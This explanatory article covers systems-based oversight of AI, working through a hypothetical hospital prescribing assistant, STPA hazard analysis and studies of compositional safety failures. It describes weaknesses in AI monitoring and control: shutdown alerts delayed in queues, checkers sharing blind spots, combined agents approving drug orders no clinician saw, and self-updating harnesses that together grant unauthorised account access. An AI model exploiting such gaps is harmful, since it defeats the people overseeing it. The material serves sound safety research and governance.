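# Systems-Based Oversight of AI: Supervising AI as One Part of a Larger Technical and Organisational System

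## What does it mean to oversee an AI system rather than a model?

Systems-based oversight is an approach to AI safety and governance that treats an AI product as one part of a larger arrangement of software, equipment, staff and rules. Its supporters want someone to judge the safety of that whole arrangement and be accountable for it. The more familiar approach concentrates on the AI model, the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A developer tests the model before release, publishes the scores, and trains it further if the scores look bad. The systems view is now part of mainstream research policy, though much of its vocabulary comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, missiles and power plants. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has separate headings for system evaluations and system safety assessment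 in its chapter on risk.

### A hospital assistant and its parts

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a hospital buys an AI assistant for its wards, and a doctor asks it to suggest an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. The assistant reads the patient's record, proposes a drug and a dose, and enters the order in the pharmacy software as a draft. The pharmacy dispenses nothing until a clinician approves the draft.

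The model, at the centre of the system, takes in text and returns text. It has no access to the record and no way to place an order except through the scaffold, the software around it, which some engineers call a harness. Here the scaffold includes the standing instructions, the retrieval step that picks which pages of the record go to the model, any memory of earlier sessions, the tools that connect to the pharmacy software, the permission to draft an order but not release one, and the doctor's screen.

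A model and its scaffold together make up an AI agent, which is software that can plan and carry out actions through other software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes testing an agent as testing the model and the scaffold, or harness, together. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what has happened. A flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. On the ward, the outcome is whether the right order is in the pharmacy software under the right patient's name.

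The deployed system is larger again, and includes the record system, the pharmacy software, the doctor, the pharmacist, the rule about who may approve what, and the night rota. This issue arose with hospital software long before chatbots. The National Academies' *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) described a "sociotechnical" system, whose behaviour comes from many interacting components. The technology on the user's desk is only one of them. Responsibility for these components is usually split. A developer trains the model, an integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer (here the hospital) uses the product.

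*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three nested levels, and its account of what changes between them also applies well outside the military, for example in hospitals. Developers cannot read a model's internal workings, so they have to judge it by its behaviour on selected inputs, which always leaves some behaviour unseen. An agent adds chains of steps in which each output becomes the next input, and an agent with memory may change after it has been tested. Once people use the product in their work, it also changes who decides what and who knows what, which can make a team better or worse at its work even if the technology stays the same.

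Suppose a patient gets twice the right dose. The model may have made an arithmetic error. Or it may have calculated correctly from a body weight recorded two years ago, because the retrieval step fetched an outdated page. Or the model's draft may have carried a clear warning, but a doctor with forty drafts in the queue approved it unread. Testing the model by itself is a good way to find the first fault, but it will not find the other two.

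### Same weights, different behaviour

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put this into a short formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the product in use. M is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. S is the scaffold, which consists of the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools. C is the context, which covers the people using the product, the kind of task, and the arrangements for supervising it.

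Their argument uses two imagined clinical deployments of the same model, with identical weights. The direct deployment passes a clinician's question to the model and returns the first answer. The clarifying deployment wraps the model in a scaffold that requires it to collect the patient's history, current medicines and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the direct deployment answers the question as asked, while the clarifying deployment identifies the missing information and withholds its recommendation until the clinician supplies it.

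The result of any test of the model alone depends only on M, so both deployments get the same score even though their behaviour differs in a way that matters to a patient with an allergy. No rule can derive two different correct predictions from one score. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer. To infer B from M, a tester has to hold S and C fixed or assume that they make no difference.

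Context can affect how a system performs as much as the scaffold can. When a deployment asks clarifying questions, doctors on a quiet ward answer them. In a crowded emergency department at three in the morning, some doctors will probably type whatever makes the questions go away, even though the model and scaffold are the same.

The logic seems hard to dispute, but the argument establishes only that a gap exists between model scores and behaviour in use. It doesn't establish how large the gap is, because the deployments are a thought experiment and f is a placeholder that nobody can calculate with. If scaffolds and wards shifted behaviour only slightly, a model score would still be a decent practical guide; the same authors' benchmark audit and scaffold experiment bear on the size of that shift. M is also one of the three terms, so changing only the model can change behaviour just as surely.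 This is one reason Vishwarupe and colleagues say that model-level evidence remains useful for what it measures.

### Evaluation, monitoring, control, oversight

Several terms for supervising AI overlap in ordinary use. Richard and colleagues distinguish three activities that come before a product goes live. Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation assesses those data against stated criteria. Someone, usually outside the test team, then weighs that assessment against need, cost and schedule to decide whether to put the product into service. Model-level evaluation scores a model on fixed inputs outside the setting where it will be used, while system-level evaluation tries the assembled product in conditions close to real use. Monitoring collects evidence after launch, while the product is handling real patients and orders.

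Control and oversight are harder to distinguish. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators and standards bodies require both without settling what either means. They propose distinguishing the two by timing and level. Control uses technical or managerial means before or during operation to try to prevent failure. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and involves detecting failures, repairing damage and giving people reasons to avoid future failures.

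In the hospital, a hard limit in the pharmacy software that blocks any order above the maximum dose is control. A monthly review of approved orders is oversight, and so is an alarm that goes off when opioid orders double within a week. The alarm helps prevent harm only if whoever hears it can act, for example by switching off the ordering tool. Manheim and Homewood make the general point that oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control.

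Systems-based oversight uses "oversight" more broadly, to mean supervision that can detect a problem, judge it and have it corrected, so it includes control. Distinguishing oversight from control is still a useful check, because a hospital can have many people reviewing an AI assistant's orders but nobody with the power to stop those orders.

Accountability is the further duty to explain what happened, answer for it and put it right. According to Manheim and Homewood, oversight can help make accountability possible but does not guarantee it. A log may show which doctor approved the double dose and still leave open whether the doctor, the hospital or the integrator should answer for it.

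### Where the system stops

The approving doctor is hard to place in this scheme. Manheim and Homewood give a factory example with the same difficulty, in which an automated line makes products and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. Management can describe this as a machine overseen by a person, or as one system that includes the person. Both descriptions fit the same factory, but Manheim and Homewood insist that the choice matters because it affects how people then manage the line.

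Where a hospital draws the boundary of an AI system affects what its safety reviewers examine. If the system includes only the software, the doctor is an outside safeguard, and reviewers assess whether the software's drafts are good enough for a doctor to check. If the system includes the whole ward, the doctor is one of its components, and reviewers have to assess how many drafts a tired doctor can read properly in an hour.

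That line is the system boundary, which separates what an overseer assesses from what the overseer treats as surroundings. The analyst chooses where to draw it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in complex engineering, describes a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises including the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, meaning a state of the system that will lead to loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the assistant, a hazard might be an active order for a dose that is dangerous to that patient. Whether harm follows depends partly on things outside the boundary, such as an unrecorded illness.

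Under this rule, different people will draw the boundary in different places. Only the developer controls the weights, and only the hospital controls the rota. Each can follow the rule and still leave out something the other is counting on.

A system boundary that is too narrow hides both causes and remedies. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes this criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by 96 experts. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, but did not include users or working procedures among the components. Dobbe argues that someone who starts from that definition will tend to look for fixes in filters and interfaces and miss training requirements, protocols or an outright ban on some use.

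Wears and Cook's *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure* describes a near miss at a hospital that raised the question of where to draw a system's boundary. The hospital's drug cabinets released medicines under computer control. A safety interlock checked each request against the hospital's order records, except in the emergency department, where staff could not wait for the check. After a troubled software upgrade, pharmacy operators began switching the interlock off. The procedure exchanged messages with every cabinet about every item in stock, and the volume of messages froze cabinets across the hospital, including one in the emergency department just as a critically ill patient needed drugs from it. The operators had assumed that the emergency cabinets would be unaffected because they did not use the interlock, but those cabinets shared a network with everything else.

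Staff searched other cabinets, a pharmacist organised runners, and the patient survived. Parts of the organisation thought the episode proved the system was safe, since staff had coped and nobody came to harm, but nurses began hoarding drugs. In *Safety Cases and Safety Reports*, Maguire (2006) argues that the two sides drew the system's boundary differently. The clinicians left themselves out of the system and saw a machine that had failed, while the managers included the clinicians and saw a system that had recovered. This explains how both sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about safety, but it is probably not the whole story. Wears and Cook also describe a hospital in financial crisis whose leaders were focused on the savings.

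Maguire points out that a larger system takes more time, people and money to analyse, so widening the boundary on a fixed budget makes the analysis less thorough. There is also no natural place to stop widening it. Dobbe treats general-purpose AI as part of a "social-ecological-technological" system that includes supply chains and planetary infrastructure. That boundary may suit an audit of environmental harm, but a hospital pharmacist could not test anything inside it. Maguire knows of no set method for deciding how far a boundary should extend, and recommends agreeing on the boundary early and writing it down with its assumptions.

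Even a written boundary goes out of date when the system includes agents. Richard and colleagues note that the tools and data sources an agent can reach are partly determined while it runs, and that some designs let an agent hand work to newly added agents. A certificate for last month's configuration may therefore not cover this month's. In their military example, another nation connects its system to one shared by a coalition. The integration is technically routine, but the old boundary also marked what each nation was answerable for, and that has changed without any national authority deciding to change it. The hospital is in much the same position if its integrator connects the assistant to the records of outside pharmacies.

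### A weak thesis and a strong one

The case for systems-based oversight has a weak and a strong version, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them. The weak version is that model tests are not enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues take this position, arguing that every claim about a deployed product should rest on evidence from the level the claim is about. This keeps model testing in place but limits what anyone may conclude from it.

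The strong thesis is that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to this in *AI safety is not a model property*, but allow "a few exceptions". They write mainly about misuse, and their best example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email made malicious by the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The exceptions are outputs that are wrong however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew that example because a model cannot determine who consented. They expect the argument to hold less strongly for accidents, and they do not call model testing useless.

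Dobbe claims, without exception, that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation". The claim rests on a definition from safety engineering, in which safety is a property of all the components working together in their environment. The conclusion follows directly from this definition, so it is less informative than it sounds. A developer could accept it and still want to know how often a model gives dangerous instructions in response to cleverly worded requests. Dobbe would call the answer a finding about reliability rather than safety, but it would be useful either way.

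O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This does not quite address the strong thesis, because O'Keefe is asking where to intervene, while the thesis is about where one can tell whether something is safe. For example, a hospital might sensibly demand a better-trained model and still have to monitor the ward to find out whether it helped.

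The weak thesis is true if even one model (M) behaves acceptably under one scaffold (S) and context (C) and dangerously under another. A single well-documented failure of a product whose model had passed its tests would support it. The strong thesis is that M alone settles almost no safety question across every S and C, and no number of such failures can show that. A case in which some fact about the model settled a safety question, whatever a hospital built around it, would weaken the strong thesis.

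## Why do safety engineers look at the whole system?

For much of the twentieth century, engineers assessed a dangerous machine by listing its components, estimating how often each would fail, and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole machine. Leveson and Thomas call this method decomposition and explain that it works only if components behave the same way alone as they do in place, no feedback loops connect them, and examining their interactions two at a time is enough. An aircraft's weight meets these conditions because it is the sum of the weights of the parts. The safety of older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting them. Software makes the conditions much harder to meet because it lets designers connect parts in more ways than they can foresee.

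Safety engineers cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, as an example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software engineers had also decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, legs and software had all done what their specifications required.

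A less serious failure happened on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Engineers call a component reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires. Safety is the absence of losses such as death or injury. Nancy Leveson, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer who did most to develop this line of thought, has long argued that people confuse the two. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists as her first lesson that a system can be highly reliable but unsafe, or safe but not highly reliable. The lander is an example of the first case. For the second, Dobbe later used AI weather prediction in aviation. The forecasts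 are sometimes wrong, but pilots have live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast usually causes financial losses rather than deaths.

Reliability and safety still overlap. Dobbe accepts that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents began with a broken part, and some accidents still begin that way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A component's good record can also mislead. Boeing's 737 MAX 8 had a subsystem called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's service in the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. For example, the tanker's version compared readings from two sensors, while the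 airliner's acted on one. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year.

The tanker's record was real evidence about a different combination of sensors, software and crew. Predicting a product's behaviour from its model's test score involves the same kind of mistake. The case isn't a pure example, though, because Boeing had changed the subsystem as well as its surroundings. A sensor also gave false readings, although the design allowed that one faulty sensor to trigger a dive.

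Kroll and colleagues present the Boeing case mainly as a lesson about incentives, because commercial pressure led the company to suppress safety work on the new subsystem. Better analysis methods would have helped only if Boeing had let its engineers use them.

### Are accidents in complex systems unavoidable?

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that some accidents are unavoidable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain the theory before criticising it in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to step in. The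 frozen drug cabinets that Wears and Cook describe had a good deal of both properties.

Perrow argued that some accidents in a system with both properties are "normal", meaning that nobody can foresee or prevent them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

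Other researchers disagreed. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, which do hazardous work with few accidents. They attributed this record to shared safety goals, a strong culture, learning from near misses, and redundancy.

Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time. In their view, Perrow wrongly treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design, separate its parts or add interlocks. They can provide safeguards, such as lifeboats on a ship, without predicting every way an accident might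 happen.

Dulac and colleagues seem right that designers have more options than Perrow allowed. But their argument partly concedes his point, since they advise against building the type of system he warned about. It also makes his theory hard to test, because anyone can decide afterwards that a system that stayed safe was loosely coupled. The practical disagreement is then whether organisations will give up some speed and functionality. In the hospital, the pharmacy dispenses nothing until a clinician approves it, which loosens the coupling between the AI assistant and the patient. Letting the assistant release its own orders would save time but tighten that coupling.

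Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, studied how safety erodes over time. In 1997 he described the control of risk as a stack of levels, with government at the top, followed by regulators, the company, its managers and its staff, and the hazardous work itself at the bottom. Laws and instructions pass down the stack, and reports of what is happening pass up. People at every level face pressure to save money and effort, so they adjust their own part of the work in ways that make sense locally. Together, these adjustments can bring the work close to an accident without anyone having chosen that.

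### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), uses a similar hierarchy. Most earlier models described an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson (2004) argued that this works well for accidents caused by broken physical parts and for fairly simple systems, but that engineers were no longer building such simple systems. STAMP describes safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and has to keep it within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when no controller enforces those constraints adequately.

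Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. For a human controller, this "process model" is a set of beliefs about what is going on, not an AI model. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when those beliefs don't match reality.

Poor feedback is a common reason for the mismatch. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals or retrained the pilots, but Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software.

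### STPA on the hospital ward

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, applies STAMP before an accident has happened. It has four steps, which can be tried on the hospital assistant.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. Here the loss is a patient's death or injury through wrong or missing treatment. They then list the hazards:

- H1: an order is active for a drug or dose that is dangerous to that patient.
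- H2: a patient who needs an antibiotic has no active order for a suitable one.

Each hazard gives the analysts a constraint when they reverse it. H1 becomes the rule that no dangerous order may be active.

**Control structure.** Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The hospital's medicines safety manager sets the approval rules and can suspend the assistant's ordering tool. The doctor approves, changes or rejects drafts. The assistant writes the drafts, and the pharmacy dispenses what the doctor approves. The diagram also shows the feedback each one receives. The
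assistant and the doctor see the patient's record and test results, and the manager sees order counts and error reports.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how each action in the diagram could cause a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four possibilities, and the table has a ward example of each.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example on the ward | Hazard |
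|---|---|---|
| Someone does not take an action that is needed | The doctor leaves a draft unapproved when the patient has pneumonia and no other antibiotic order | H2 |
| Someone takes an action that causes a hazard | The doctor approves a dose that the assistant calculated from a two-year-old body weight, although the patient has since lost a third of that weight | H1 |
| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor approves a draft that was safe in the morning, after an afternoon blood test has shown failing kidneys | H1 |
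| Someone stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The manager suspends the ordering tool after a series of errors but ends the suspension before the integrator has fixed the cause | H1 |

Finally, the analysts identify **loss scenarios**, which explain why someone would act in this way. A doctor might approve the dose based on the old weight because the screen shows the dose without the weight or its date, so the doctor lacks feedback. The doctor may also approve it because they believe the assistant uses this morning's weight, which is a faulty process model. Or the hospital may have planned the night rota on the assumption that checking a draft takes ten seconds.

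Each scenario suggests a requirement. The integrator could display the weight and its date beside the dose, or make the software refuse any weight more than a few days old. The hospital could limit how many drafts one doctor handles in a shift. The analysts then repeat the process on the changed system, because a remedy can create a new hazard. If the software refuses old weights and nobody can weigh a very ill patient at night, the patient may wait hours for an antibiotic, which is hazard H2.

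### Mistaking a reliable model for a safe product

Dobbe and Kroll and colleagues believe that AI research is repeating the confusion between reliability and safety. Dobbe's main example is the International AI Safety Report's statement that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from a model. Dobbe reads this as a statement about reliability, which further training may improve without supporting any claim that a product is safe. Dobbe also makes the much larger claim that safe general-purpose AI is an "oxymoron".

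In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe recounts that the US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged human error but also criticised the design. Tesla had not designed the automation to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and drivers could stop paying attention for long periods. The missing ability was a limit of the component, and the inattention made that limit deadly. Dobbe suggests two constraints. Tesla could make such trucks detectable or restrict Autopilot to places where missing one would do no harm, and it should also prevent long periods of inattention.

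The "AUC" in the title of Kroll and colleagues' paper stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model separates two kinds of case. They accept that developers need tests for accuracy, bias, robustness and alignment. But they object that companies treat good results as proof of safety, and add filters or certify models when they should be governing the whole system.

One of their own cases only partly supports looking at the whole system. A US healthcare model chose which patients would get extra care, using past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. An organisation chose that measure, and social inequality made the choice harmful. But a tester could detect the underestimate by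 comparing the model's scores with patients' health, without examining how any clinic worked.

The argument from past disasters has another weakness. Kroll and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, so the cases show how accidents can happen even when the parts are reliable, but not how often this happens.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the accident causes that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. The published trials on AI are more modest.

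*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) compares STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists the ways each part or step can fail. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight industry specialists, then applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models. For the stage that prepares the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. One of the more original findings was that a filter for removing non-English text could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and so might make the image generator less useful to artists from those groups. Examining the development process revealed a problem that testing a finished model could easily miss, but the finding came from FMEA, so it is not evidence that STPA is the better method.

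Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin-dosing program and image generators. The control diagrams showed that although the physician officially makes the decision about sepsis, the software starts to control the physician if the hospital requires physicians to use the warning. The analysis also found missing feedback between the teams that build datasets and the teams that train models on them. STPA needed some changes because engineers usually apply it to equipment with fixed abilities, while these systems could change through retraining or spread to new uses faster than anyone updated the safeguards.

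In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) report the trial closest to the hospital assistant. They studied a clinician working with diagnostic AI and identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The problems include accepting the AI's diagnosis without checking it and ignoring good advice. But they left out data quality and algorithm failures to concentrate on the interaction, so they would probably have missed an out-of-date body weight. They built a prototype screen to address the problems they found, but have not yet tested it with clinicians.

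In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they showed how safety staff could order a shutdown too late because the alert was waiting in a queue or the company's procedure took too long. They also applied a related method to the companies' published safety frameworks and found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. Tests of the model would not reveal either problem. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have a role with authority to reduce deployment without disclosing it, and that they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice.

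None of these trials checked its list of hazards against accidents that happened later. They are good evidence that STPA can find plausible hazards outside the model, but they cannot show how many it misses.

### What the method cannot do

An STPA analysis is limited by the analysts' diagram of the control structure. If they leave out the night rota, they are unlikely to find the scenarios it causes. *Beyond the ML Model* warns that results can differ drastically with the chosen scope, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents. They regard this as normal for such methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements so that others can challenge them.

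The time required is another difficulty. *Beyond the ML Model* reports 10 to 12 hours of the lead researcher's time for each method at each stage, after all the interviews and workshops. Unlike Leveson and Thomas, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Some researchers now use language models to speed it up, which creates another AI product to assess. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes running STPA on one such tool.

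STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random, as metal parts roughly do, so a precise figure can be falsely reassuring. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. This is a fair warning about bad estimates, but a hospital with 22 loss scenarios and enough money to fix three still has to choose which three. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because the data they would need are not public.

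STPA's most serious limit for general-purpose AI is that it needs a stated purpose. Analysts can't say which actions are unsafe until they know what the system is for. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image generators, whose possible uses are open-ended, so they analysed one use, making and sharing images for a storyboard. The ward analysis above also covers only one use, antibiotic orders. If doctors start using the assistant to write discharge letters, the hospital needs a new list of hazards and a new control diagram. A developer whose model is used in thousands of products cannot do this work for all of them and has to rely on integrators and deployers for most of it.

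## Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Safety is not always compositional, meaning that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, as Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Checking each part separately would save a great deal of work, but it is not enough. If a developer certifies a model and an integrator certifies the tools, a hospital that connects them still needs to study the combination.

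### Two harmless agents

Suppose the hospital requires a clinician to see every drug order before the drug reaches a patient. The antibiotic assistant can draft orders but cannot approve them. The hospital then buys a second agent to clear paperwork, which can approve items in the queue but cannot write orders. Neither agent can break the rule alone, because the assistant's drafts wait for a clinician and the second agent approves only orders that doctors wrote. If both agents work on the same queue, however, the second agent can approve the assistant's drafts, and the pharmacy may dispense an order that no clinician has seen.

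Spera's proof has the same structure. Call the ability to draft u₁, the ability to approve u₂ and the forbidden result f. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything the set can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

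The first two sets are safe and their union is not, which completes the proof.

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, where an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. Neither drafting nor approving is enough on its own to produce an unseen order, so a correct graph has no arrow leading to f, and f looks unreachable. Adding the arrows would mark each harmless agent as dangerous by itself. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, in which one link can start from several capabilities at once. Spera accepts that an engineer could also add an artificial "both present" node to an ordinary graph, but they would first have to notice that the combination matters.

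Spera also acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Security specialists, for example, have long studied attackers who combine two modest permissions into a serious one. The application to AI agents is new. The theorem establishes only that unsafe combinations of safe parts exist, not how many there are, how likely they are or how much harm they do.

Spera's data address the first only slightly. In 42.6% of roughly 900 recorded tool-using tasks from two public benchmarks, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. Most such steps are harmless, so this figure is not an accident rate. For example, a travel agent program may need both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. An automated rule did much of the labelling, and Spera has yet to report the planned replication on two more benchmarks.

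Combinations can still be checked despite the theorem. Given a full list of capabilities and rules, a program can compute the closure in time proportional to the size of the list. That list is much harder to write for a language model than for a drug cabinet, because nobody knows everything the model can do.

### The same agents in a different order

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an experiment on loan applications to look for failures that arise from combining agents. "Topology" here means which agents see which others' work, in what order, and how the system turns their outputs into a decision. The researchers generated 5,760 fictional applications, covering every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four copies of one model assessed each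 application, each instructed to act in a different role, as a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator or a risk manager.

In the sequential version, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent decided. In the parallel version, the four agents worked separately and another copy of the model acted as judge. The main comparison is between two open Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

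| Result | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, lowest and highest of 24 orders | 36.4% to 95.4% | 71.5% to 93.2% |
| Agreement between agents in sequence | about 90% | over 99.9% |
| Errors that later agents corrected | about 20% | under 0.1% |
| Parallel version: approval of low-credit applicants | 95% | 75% |
| Parallel version: approval of high-credit applicants | 100% | 90% |

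With the small model, the same agents approved about a third of the applications in one order and nearly all of them in another. Orders that began with the risk manager or the regulator generally led to fewer approvals. With Qwen 2.5 72B, a large model from a different developer, the highest and lowest approval rates differed by about 21 points across the eight orders the researchers tried.

Bajaj and colleagues explain the near-total agreement in the larger models as a cascade, in which later agents treat an early judgement as evidence and go along with it. Small choices of wording also affect later agents. When one agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers further down the chain treated this as a warning, and refusals rose by 23% compared with neutral wording.

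Running the agents in parallel removes the order effect, but with the small model it caused what the paper calls functional collapse, in which the judge approved 98.3% of all applications. Approval rates were then almost equal across ethnic groups, so the system could pass a fairness test even though it had nearly stopped assessing credit.

The paper's full title adds that safety and fairness do not depend on "Model Scale or Alignment". The paper's results contradict the claim about scale. Moving from the 3B model to the 70B model cut the spread between orders from 59 points to 21.7 and prevented the collapse. Only the cascades got worse. The experiment could not test the claim about alignment, because it never compared a well-aligned model with a badly aligned one.

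The large-model results also have a simpler explanation than the one in the paper. If later agents almost never depart from the first, the group's approval rate is roughly the first agent's own rate, and the first agent sees only the application. Most of the 21.7-point spread would then reflect differences between roles working alone, such as a risk manager and a data scientist. Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' separate approval rates differ by much less than this, which is hard to reconcile with 99.9% agreement. On this reading, order still matters because it determines whose judgement counts, but anyone who knew the order could predict the outcome by testing the first agent alone.

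The experiment supports the modest conclusion that how a system is arranged can change outcomes a great deal, even when the model stays the same. The loans were fictional and the models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Updates that pass their tests separately

A hospital is more likely to change one agent gradually than to rearrange a committee of agents. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies scaffolds that update themselves from experience by adding memories, rewriting prompts, saving reusable procedures and acquiring tools. In its introductory example, one update adds Bob to the list of people who may use the company's bank accounts, and another stores a new bank account in memory. Each update is harmless on its own, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

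To find real cases, the researchers ran the same request four times for each pair of updates: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the first three runs were safe and each single update still let the agent do its job. All the runs used one model, Qwen3-32B, and nobody designed any of the updates as an attack.

They found 43 pairs of updates that failed only in combination: 22 of 157 eligible pairs (14%) in a simulated bank, 2 of 11 (18%) on a general agent-safety benchmark, and 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on a security benchmark with ten kinds of professional agent. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were safe singly and in every pair but unsafe all together, so a team that tested every pair would still have approved them.

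This is better evidence than the loan experiment that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, because the researchers first checked that the parts were safe. The percentages deserve less weight. The bank figure comes from 60 versions of a single refund calculation and a pool of only 11 updates, so its 22 failures are closely related, and the 18% figure represents just two cases. Zhang and colleagues write that they were not trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed products. Language models also vary from run to run, so an unsafe fourth run could be due to chance. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking tool calls and their effects for evidence that the violation needed both updates.

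The work of testing every combination grows quickly. An agent with ten versions each of its memory, prompts and tools has 30 items to test separately, but 300 pairs and 1,000 triples that combine different kinds. Zhang and colleagues propose checking only the combinations that the agent uses as it works. This left at most 1.3% of eligible pairs failing.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

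A common remedy for an unreliable checker is to add a second one, but how much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things, as well as on how accurate each is. Suppose two AI checkers review the hospital's orders and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.25% of dangerous orders (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000. If they always miss the same orders, both will miss 5%, or 500 in 10,000, and the second checker adds nothing.

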